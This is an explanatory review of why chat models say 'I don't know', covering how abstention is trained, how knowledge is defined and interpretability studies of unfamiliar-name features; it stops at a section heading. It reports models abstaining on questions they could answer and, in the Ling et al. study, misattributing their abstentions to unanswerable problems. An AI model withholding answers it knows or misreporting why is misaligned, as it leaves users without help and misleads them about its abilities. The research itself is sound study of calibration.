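# Abstention in Instruction-Tuned Language Models and the Learning of New Facts

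## What does it mean for a chat model to abstain?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer people's questions. A chat model abstains when it responds to a factual question with "I don't know", or something similar, because the answer is unknown or uncertain. Abstention is useful because the model would otherwise usually make up an answer. But a model may also abstain on a question it could have answered correctly, in which case the abstention is unwarranted.

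Orla Venstrand is an invented musician. A base model, meaning a language model before any chat training, continues the words "Orla Venstrand plays the" with something plausible, perhaps "violin". When a chat model is asked what instrument she plays, it replies that it has no information about a musician of that name. Somebody then writes a one-page biography in which Venstrand plays the hurdy-gurdy, fine-tunes the chat model on it (trains the finished model a little more, on this text), and asks again. One would naturally expect the model to now answer "the hurdy-gurdy".

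A chat model's test score often doesn't show whether it abstained or answered wrongly. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google chat model, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, events later than its original training data. They then asked it exam-style questions, such as what heat index a town in the Philippines recorded on a certain day. The model got 11% right. Answers were marked only as right or wrong, so an "I don't know" and a wrong temperature both earned nothing.

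Other tests gave much better results. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a model that could usually complete sentences like "x is from" after training on profiles of invented people. Without that training, the model could recall nothing about them. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare their scores fairly, but one difference that matters a good deal is that Zhao and colleagues asked questions, while the test on invented people had the model complete sentences.

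### How a base model becomes a chat model

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer feeds the network a very large amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens), which does not reward the model for declining to guess. Anthropic's plain-language account *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that a model in training must always supply a guess for the next word. For example, if a text says that a musician "plays the", an instrument is a good prediction for what follows, even when the musician's name is new to the model.

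Instruction tuning then turns the base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which repeats the same prediction exercise on a much smaller set of example conversations with good replies. The model learns to produce similar replies, including any "I don't know" among them. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model generates its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Whether an honest "I don't know" outscores a confident guess depends on how the designers choose to score each.

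These later stages use far less text than pretraining, yet they can quickly teach a model a stock phrase. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked how likely a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, was to finish the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" with a denial of inner experience. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability was still near zero. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied it by about 200, and instruction tuning used only 0.65 billion tokens, about one six-thousandth as much text. This is only indirect evidence about "I don't know", because denying feelings is different from admitting ignorance. Still, it would be odd if a stock admission of ignorance were hard to teach when a stock denial of feelings takes so little text.

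Chat models also take input in a particular layout, the chat format, in which special markers show where the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply each begin. The network processes the whole conversation as one long text, and the reply is whatever follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A biography of Orla Venstrand has no such markers. Fine-tuning on it trains the model to continue a biography, and it is an open question how much of what the model learns carries over to answering a user.

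Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, the add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 (8 columns in B, 8 rows in A) hold 65,536 in total. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers for GPT-3, with quality as good as or better than full fine-tuning on the models it tested. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA for their Wikipedia experiment.

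### Other reasons for not answering

Researchers don't all define "abstention" the same way. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, applies the term to any refusal to answer a query and groups the reasons for refusing by whether they concern the question itself, the model's knowledge, or human values. This definition is too broad for studying what happens when a model learns new facts, because new facts could resolve only the refusals that come from a lack of knowledge.

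A safety refusal is a refusal on grounds of harm. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of requests to contrast it with abstention. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" calls for abstention because the novel does not exist, while the model should answer the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for a refusal, though the model may know how to do it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used templates such as a request for somebody's phone number. The model has nothing to retrieve if the person is fictional, and the request raises a privacy problem if the person is real. The replies can read much the same in both cases, so their wording is a poor guide to whether the model abstained or refused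 for safety. Son and colleagues also found that the internal processes behind the two partly overlap.

Some questions have no answer. UnknownBench, a test set that *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses, includes questions with false premises and questions about concepts made from invented words. Ambiguous questions are similar. Itai and colleagues give the example of asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which has no single answer until the user adds a year. The right response is to point out the problem, and the automatic grader in *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts that as an abstention, along with a plain "I don't know".

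The question about Orla Venstrand is hard to classify. She doesn't exist, so strictly speaking it also has no answer, unless someone writes a fictional biography that supplies one. But her name doesn't distinguish her from a real musician too obscure to appear in the training data, which is why experimenters like to use invented people and events. *FictionalQA* (2025) supplies 1,500 documents built from 100 invented scenarios, with questions that real-world knowledge should not help to answer. If a model answers one correctly, the answer almost certainly came from the documents.

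A model may also abstain because of its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, which developers sometimes state in the system prompt. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) reproduces a template that gives December 2023 as the cutoff and July 2024 as today's date. Given those dates, a model can decline a question about 2025 just by comparing dates, whatever its weights contain. This rule is sensible unless someone fine-tunes the model on news from 2025 and leaves the old cutoff in the prompt, because the model could then decline questions it has learned to answer.

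A model may also abstain on recent events without mentioning a cutoff. *SEAT* (2025), a paper on adding knowledge while preserving abstention, includes a sample reply to a question about whom Steve Witkoff met in Moscow in April 2025 (the answer is Vladimir Putin). The model responds that it has no information about such a meeting and that the user may be mistaken. This is ordinary abstention due to lack of knowledge, although the reply does not clearly separate having no record of the meeting from doubting that it happened.

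### Knowledge, hallucination and calibration

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, without documents or search. A model that answers "hurdy-gurdy" shows parametric knowledge if the Venstrand biography isn't in the chat, but only reading if a user has pasted the biography in.

A hallucination is a confident answer that is false or unsupported by anything the model has learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for plausible but incorrect statements that a model makes instead of admitting uncertainty. The definitions differ on lucky guesses. If Venstrand were a real violinist whom no training text had mentioned, a confident answer of "violin" would be correct but unsupported, so it would be a hallucination only under the first definition.

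A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), citing earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, describes larger models as reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But a well-calibrated model can still answer every question, because abstaining also requires a rule for how much confidence is enough. Wen and colleagues describe systems that abstain when confidence falls below an explicit threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

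### Four outcomes

A question with a definite answer leaves two things to ask about the model: does it know the answer, and does it give one?

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **It knows** | Normally a correct answer. After fine-tuning: "the hurdy-gurdy". | Unwarranted abstention. After fine-tuning: "I have no information about her", although the hurdy-gurdy comes out under another prompt. |
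| **It does not know** | Hallucination, even if the guess happens to be right. Before fine-tuning: "the violin". | Warranted abstention. Before fine-tuning: "I have no information about her". |

Unwarranted abstention is hard to study because both cells on the right contain the same reply, and "I don't know" doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. One remedy is to ask twice, as in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025). Models may decline questions on the first pass, and on the second they are told to answer the ones they declined. A correct answer on the second pass suggests that the model knew the answer when it declined.

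Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran a similar test with logic problems, in which a model reads some premises and judges a conclusion true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When they removed the option and re-ran the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right.

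Ling and colleagues interpret this as models denying an ability they have, but the 66% score supports a weaker version of that claim. Random guessing would score 50%, so 66% is consistent with the models solving about a third of these problems and guessing on the rest. The effect also nearly disappeared on multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and general knowledge, where the models picked "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that some cases belong in the upper-right cell, at least for reasoning problems, but it is much weaker evidence about recalled facts.

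It also shows that asking a model why it abstained won't establish the real reason. The models were given a choice between two explanations, their own inability or an unanswerable problem, and they chose the unanswerable problem in at least 94.6% of cases.

### What counts as knowing?

The table oversimplifies by treating "knows" as a yes or no. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) tested facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in", and credited the model with a fact if its top-ranked word was correct. Rewording the sentence can change the result, so when a model fails, it may lack the fact, or the prompt may just have failed to elicit it.

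One response is to define knowledge over many prompts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) considers the probability P(a | q) that the model gives the right answer a to each prompt q asking for a fact. If P(a | q) is above a threshold for every q, the knowledge is "prompt-agnostic". If it is below the threshold for every q, the fact lies outside the model's knowledge. If it is above the threshold for some prompts and below it for others, the knowledge is "prompt-sensitive". *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likens prompt-sensitive knowledge to the "unknown knowns" in the familiar quadrant of knowns and unknowns.

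Experimenters can't try every wording, so they sample. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) shows the model different sets of worked examples before each question and counts how often the answer is correct. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if the model's most likely answer is always correct and "Unknown" if no sampled answer is, with grades in between. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses a similar scale to decide which facts are new to a model. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) acknowledges that a model may know an answer it doesn't generate, but still treats a failure to produce the answer as not knowing it.

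The gap between the two can be large. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer is correct. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers the model generated were wrong. In some of these cases, when the researchers added the true answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above all the wrong ones.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration. The researchers trained two copies of a small language model on the same invented capitals, always as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". Before that, they had trained one copy on other capitals in five request forms (wordings or formats for requesting a fact) and the other on statements only. Afterwards, both copies completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. Given "- Capital of X:", a form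 that neither had been trained on, the copy trained on varied forms was right 97.7% of the time and the statements-only copy 0%. Training the statements-only copy four times as long on the invented capitals did not help.

For the study of abstention, it is sensible to say that the copy that scored 0% knows the capitals. An abstention is unwarranted if the model could have answered correctly, so a model should count as knowing a fact when some fair way of asking reliably brings out the answer. Without the reliability requirement, a coin flip on a true-or-false question would count as knowledge. Jang and colleagues used small models and scored them only on whether the right capital appeared, so their experiment separates having a fact from retrieving it but doesn't show a chat model claiming ignorance.

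### The puzzle

A chat model trained on Orla Venstrand's biography might still reply that it has no information about her for several possible reasons, each of which would need a different fix. The facts may never have been stored in the weights. They may be stored, but a chat question fails to retrieve them. Or the model may be able to retrieve the answer but still abstain out of habit. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default, and that recognizing a familiar name switches this default off.

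The same fine-tuning may also make the model hallucinate about other subjects. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model on facts absent from its pretraining raised the risk of hallucination. When asked about another invented musician, one with no biography, the fine-tuned model may now name an instrument where it used to abstain. If learning new facts makes a model abstain less, it should start answering questions about those facts first. Why would it still abstain when the answer is the hurdy-gurdy, which was in its training data, but guess about people who appear in no text?

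## Where does the habit of saying "I don't know" come from?

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for declining to guess, so a chat model that says "I have no information about Orla Venstrand" must have learned to do so mostly in later training. The obvious way to teach this is to include similar replies in the instruction-tuning data, but it is hard to decide which questions should get them.

### Training a model to guess, or to withhold

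John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, explained the difficulty in a public lecture at UC Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News transcribed. The Decoder reports that he divided hallucinations into roughly two types. Some occur because the model is completing a pattern, for example when it doesn't express its uncertainty, doesn't question a premise, or continues a mistake it has already made. Others occur because the model guesses wrong.

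Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts held with varying confidence. Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of conversations adds little to this graph and mainly teaches the model how to turn it into replies. Suppose a training example answers a question about what an obscure musician played with "the bassoon". If that fact is in the graph, the model learns to look up what it knows and report it. If it isn't, the model can't look it up, and the example, though accurate, pushes the model towards making up an answer and stating it confidently.

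The writer can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A writer who doesn't know what the musician plays may honestly put "I don't know", even though the model's training data mentioned the musician's bassoon many times. This trains the model to withhold what it knows. The right reply therefore depends on what this particular model knows, which the writer can't see. Schulman pointed out that copying a stronger model's replies causes the same problem, because a small model trained on ChatGPT's correct answers has to imitate confident statements of many facts that ChatGPT knew but the small model doesn't. Schulman preferred reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers.

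### Testing the model before writing the replies

Another remedy is to first find out what the model knows. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this with open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, starting with questions that had known answers.

1. The pretrained model answers each question once.
2. A program compares its answers with the correct ones. Questions the model got right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
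3. Each training example gives the question and the correct answer, then asks whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. Examples from the certain set end with "I am sure", and the others with "I am unsure".
4. The model trains on these examples by ordinary next-token prediction. Only the answer and the statement of certainty count towards the loss.

The fine-tuned model then answers each new question and says whether it is sure. To measure how well this works, Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and computed average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. With the largest model, on topics included in training, R-Tuning scored 94.4 against 94.0 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and 68.9 against 51.9 on MMLU,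 a multiple-choice exam. Both losses were on topics left out of training.

The accuracy of R-Tuning's labels depends on the test used to assign them. A model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by luck, and R-Tuning labels those guesses "I am sure". It may also label a fact "I am unsure" when the model would have given it if the question were worded differently, which is a mild version of the withholding mistake Schulman describes.

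Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model each question ten times and measuring how much its answers varied, using the entropy

u = −Σ p(a | q) ln p(a | q),

where p(a | q) is the share of the ten answers to question q that were a. Ten identical answers give u = 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest u got "I am unsure". This generally worked better than the single test and needs no answer key for sorting the questions, but it will label a firmly held false belief "I am sure".

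Oddly, R-Tuning's examples still include the correct answers to questions that the model got wrong. If Schulman is right, these examples still train the model to guess, but with a warning added. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to how chat models abstain.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure, called knowledge probing, that Meta used on a full-scale chat model. Meta's principle was that training after pretraining should make a model "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Llama 3 writes a factual question from a snippet of pretraining data and answers it several times. It then scores the answers for correctness, using the snippet as a reference, and for informativeness. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a reply that declines to answer,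 and Meta uses that reply for training.

The word "consistently" makes this more cautious than R-Tuning's single test, because a fact the model sometimes gets right doesn't receive an "I don't know". The informativeness score excludes replies that were already vague or noncommittal, since these don't need correcting.

All these questions are about text from the pretraining data, so Meta was training Llama 3 to abstain on facts that it had probably read but couldn't reproduce. If a chat model learned to abstain in this way, having Orla Venstrand's biography in its training data is no reason to expect an answer about her. It would have to be able to recall the hurdy-gurdy when asked.

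Both procedures are old, and developers have long since replaced the models involved. Recent launch announcements are much less detailed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* credits the new models with advances in factuality and describes their training as similar to that of GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show which questions OpenAI pairs with "I don't know".

### What a model falls back on

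Developers cannot label every question a user might ask, so these procedures are useful only if the habit spreads to new questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, hypothesize that it spreads because, on unfamiliar questions, a model defaults to the kind of answer that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

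When a fine-tuning question is familiar, the pretrained network already contains useful links between the question and its answer, and training can build on them. When it is unfamiliar, those links are largely missing, so the individual answer is hard to learn. But the model can still reduce its total loss by making one well-chosen "blind guess" for all the unfamiliar questions:

P_unf(y) = argmin over P of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ).

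The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, sᵢ is the training signal for example i (a target reply or a reward), and L is the loss. P(y) is the probability of giving reply y, which is the same for every question. With the usual loss, −log P(sᵢ), the best P(y) matches the proportion of unfamiliar examples that have reply y. If 70% of them have the reply "I don't know", the model should give that reply with probability 70%.

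Kang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and report supporting results with another, Mistral 7B. On MMLU, they fine-tuned two copies. The first copy's training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second copy's were spread the same way on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones the answer was always B or C, half the time each. Both copies favoured the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the questions got less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, while the second's moved towards half B and half C. Nothing about a hard question makes B or C more likely, so the second copy's preference must have come from the unfamiliar training examples.

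They then used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and measured unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers from the pretrained model were wrong. They compared three ways of labelling the same kind of data:

| Replies in the fine-tuning data | What happened as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
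| As many "I don't know" replies as in the second row, but on random questions | No change in the mix of answers and "I don't know" |

The third row shows that selective abstention depends on which questions in the data get "I don't know" replies, not on how many do. It also reproduces Schulman's withholding mistake. Some of the random labels fell on questions the model could answer, and the model went on to say "I don't know" to familiar test questions as readily as to unfamiliar ones.

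The evidence for the other half of Schulman's argument is weaker. The model in the first row made up answers, but base models guess too, and the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned only on familiar questions. So training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions might teach the model to guess, or it might just fail to stop the model from guessing. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* tests this more directly by varying how many unknown facts the training data contains.

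Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 for one model and 0 for another. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

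Reward models, the networks that developers often use to score replies in reinforcement learning, also guess when a reply is unfamiliar. A reward model tended to rate unfamiliar replies as correct if all the unfamiliar replies in its training data were correct, and as false if they were all false. A reward model that rates unfamiliar replies as correct could give an invented biography a high score and so train a chat model to write more of them. Kang and colleagues therefore built "conservative" reward models that avoid scoring replies too highly, and found that these made reinforcement learning better at reducing false statements in biographies and plot summaries.

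### From unfamiliar questions to strange names

If a developer labels data as in the second row of the table, many questions about minor musicians, small villages and forgotten novels will have the same reply. The model would have to learn a separate fact to answer each question correctly, but it can learn this reply as a single rule, which is to say "I don't know" when it recalls nothing relevant. An unfamiliar name is a convenient clue that the rule applies, so the model also follows it when asked about Orla Venstrand, even though no training example mentioned her. The default that Anthropic found in Claude, which a familiar name switches off, looks like what this process would produce, though other kinds of training might produce it too.

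Extending Kang and colleagues' results from questions to names is an inference, because they sorted questions by how well the pretrained model could answer them. By that measure, a question about the shoe size of a very famous person would count as unfamiliar. Their experiments show that the model could tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, but not how. It might have relied on the name, on a failure to retrieve an answer, or on both.

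These possibilities lead to different predictions about fine-tuning on Venstrand's biography. If abstention depends on whether the name is familiar, training on the biography could make the name familiar enough that the model stops abstaining and guesses, even when it can't recall the hurdy-gurdy. If abstention depends on retrieval, the model should keep abstaining until it can recall the instrument in a chat.

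The idea of a blind guess needs to be looser outside multiple-choice tests, because the guess presumably still depends on the wording of the question. A model can use that wording to choose a suitable kind of answer, such as an instrument rather than a river, as a base model does when it continues "plays the" with "violin". Unlike most answers, "I don't know" fits almost any factual question, which probably helps it spread.

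### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. This includes truthfulness about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

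The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detail about when to say "I don't know". It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model with no leading guess can say "I don't know", while one with a decent but doubtful guess should say something like "I think". The rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does.

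The Spec's examples treat needless hedging as a fault too. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a string of 32 characters that a program computes from the word. This hash appears all over the web, so the model should simply give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor issue. The model hasn't memorized the hash of "gremlin", so if asked for that, it should say that it isn't sure and suggest a tool. In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The Spec rejects both a confident explanation and a reply that says only that everything is speculation.

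By this ranking, a chat model that has learned about the hurdy-gurdy and still says "I don't know" has done worse than one that says "I think it's the hurdy-gurdy", but better than one that says "the violin". The ranking only puts the outcomes in order, without measuring how far apart they are, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 1 point and no answer scores 0. If a hedged wrong answer scores −1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a hedged wrong answer scores −9, which fits the ranking equally well, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

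OpenAI has since revised this document and retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the October 2026 version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. This overall judgment doesn't establish that every example about hedging still applies.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for much the same balance with fewer rules. Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. It lists needless caveats as a familiar failure of over-caution and discourages deliberate vagueness, but it allows Claude to openly decline to answer a question.

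These documents describe intended behavior, which the models don't always match. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a training target that current models may not yet meet. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models with their developers' published guidelines and found consistent gaps. Developers also keep adjusting the balance after release. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

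### How far the experiments explain today's models

The best-tested part of this explanation is that the replies paired with unfamiliar training examples shape how a model answers other unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues changed those replies while holding the rest of the training fixed, and the models' behaviour changed as predicted. But they used small models and fairly short fine-tuning, whereas a commercial chat model goes through several stages of training that could strengthen or undo the effect.

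Meta reports that it deliberately trained Llama 3 to abstain based on what the model knew. But its account of this step, which it calls knowledge probing, gives no before-and-after score, so it is unclear how much of Llama 3's abstention came from it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published norms showing that they want some abstention from their current models. Most of the training data is private, so it is an inference that they got it by attaching "I don't know" to questions the model had failed. Human raters who preferred honest replies, or rewards that penalized wrong answers, could have had a similar effect.

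Whatever method developers now use to train chat models to say "I don't know", it probably tracks what the model knows, at least roughly. Chat models readily answer questions about famous people and abstain much more on obscure ones. In the TriviaQA experiment, this difference appeared when "I don't know" labels were matched to the model's knowledge, but not when they were assigned at random. A rough match would still put some "I don't know" labels on facts the model could have recalled, and by Schulman's argument each of those labels trains it to withhold what it knows.

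## What happens inside a model when it meets an unfamiliar name?

When a chat model abstains, its reply doesn't show whether it did so because a name was unfamiliar or because it failed to retrieve an answer. Researchers have therefore examined the model's internal activity while it processes questions about unfamiliar names, and altered that activity to see whether the reply changes.

### Reading and changing internal activity

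A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds a value to each number in the list. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines which token is likely to come next.

A list of 2,560 numbers can be treated as a position in a space with 2,560 dimensions. Many properties of a text, such as whether its tone is positive or negative, seem to correspond to directions in this space. Researchers call a direction with a recognizable meaning a feature, and the feature is active when the position lies some way along that direction.

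Features are hard to find by inspecting single neurons, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so uses each neuron for several. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each list x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction from a large dictionary, each a is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the number of a's above zero, so the autoencoder describes each list with only a few features. The dictionary in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32,768 features, and any one list uses 50 of them. Researchers name the features by looking at the texts on which they are active, so a label such as "unfamiliar name" is an interpretation.

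A feature could be active whenever a model abstains and still have nothing to do with the cause. Steering tests for this. While the model is running, the researcher adds some multiple of the feature's direction,

x_new = x + αd,

and lets the model finish its reply. If a positive α turns answers into "I don't know" and a negative α does the reverse, the direction influences abstention. But a large enough α can break the model altogether. Itai and colleagues found that replies often collapsed into repeated tokens at high strengths. A steering result therefore means more if a gentle push was enough.

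### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude declines to answer by default, as they report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a tool with 30 million features, related to the sparse autoencoder, to trace which features activated or inhibited which others for a particular prompt.

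Haiku doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

When the model was given the chat question, features related to sport pushed it towards naming a sport, but a group of features labelled "can't answer" pushed it more strongly towards an apology. Features that are active on chat prompts in general directly activated the "can't answer" group, so the model seems to decline by default in chats. A further group, for unfamiliar names, added to this tendency. It too seems to be on by default whenever a name appears, since a generic feature for first names helps to activate it.

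When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead of Michael Batkin, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. A model that works this way doesn't need a separate mechanism for detecting what it doesn't recognize, because it abstains unless it recognizes something.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the features directly:

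| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen the known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | Suppress the known-answer features | The model sometimes replies with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Activate the unfamiliar-name features | Not enough to make the model decline |

The first two results support the explanation. The third was unexpected, because a strong signal that the name is unfamiliar should have pushed the model towards declining. Perhaps the features for Jordan were still suppressing the "can't answer" group. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they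 published were successes. The results are good evidence that the mechanism exists in one model, but they don't show how often the model relies on it.

The same circuit may explain a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, while no known-answer features were active for Batson. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline.

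Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. This supports the view that abstention depends on the name, because the model should have declined if abstention depended on successful retrieval. But this is only one example, and some of the features involved are labelled "known answer" and may respond to more than names.

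### The signal exists before chat training

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

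They then scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active at the last token, minus the share of unknown names. For unknown-entity features they reversed the subtraction. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity and kept the top ones, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The top features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

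The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, but they also controlled abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the small chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some without steering and almost all when they added the unknown-entity feature. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write in that feature's direction, it declined far fewer. Adding the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

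The base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so abstention training can connect that distinction to a new reply, "I don't know", without having to teach it. This would help explain how Kang and colleagues' models applied the habit to new questions after fairly short fine-tuning. However, the steering was strong here too, with an added vector about twice the magnitude of the activations it was added to. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

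The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. When Gemma 2 retrieves a fact about a song, its early layers combine information from the title's tokens at the last token of the title. Later, attention heads, which move information between tokens, extract the relevant fact and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the answer will start. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-entity feature increased it.

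A signal that a name is unfamiliar can both make the model more likely to decline and stop it from retrieving the fact, which makes the two explanations of abstention harder to separate. If that signal stayed active for Venstrand after fine-tuning, the fact about the hurdy-gurdy could be stored in the weights but never reach the point where the model starts its answer.

Base models have this information but don't use it to hold back. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested the Pythia base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data. They replaced real names with invented ones and checked samples of both against the training text. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

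A simple classifier could distinguish real names from invented ones using the models' internal activity. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, its AUROC was above 0.9. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a random real name as more likely to be real than a random invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet even for invented people, the models were much more likely to give a specific completion, such as a particular town as someone's birthplace, than a safe one such as "his hometown".

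### An early answer and a late correction

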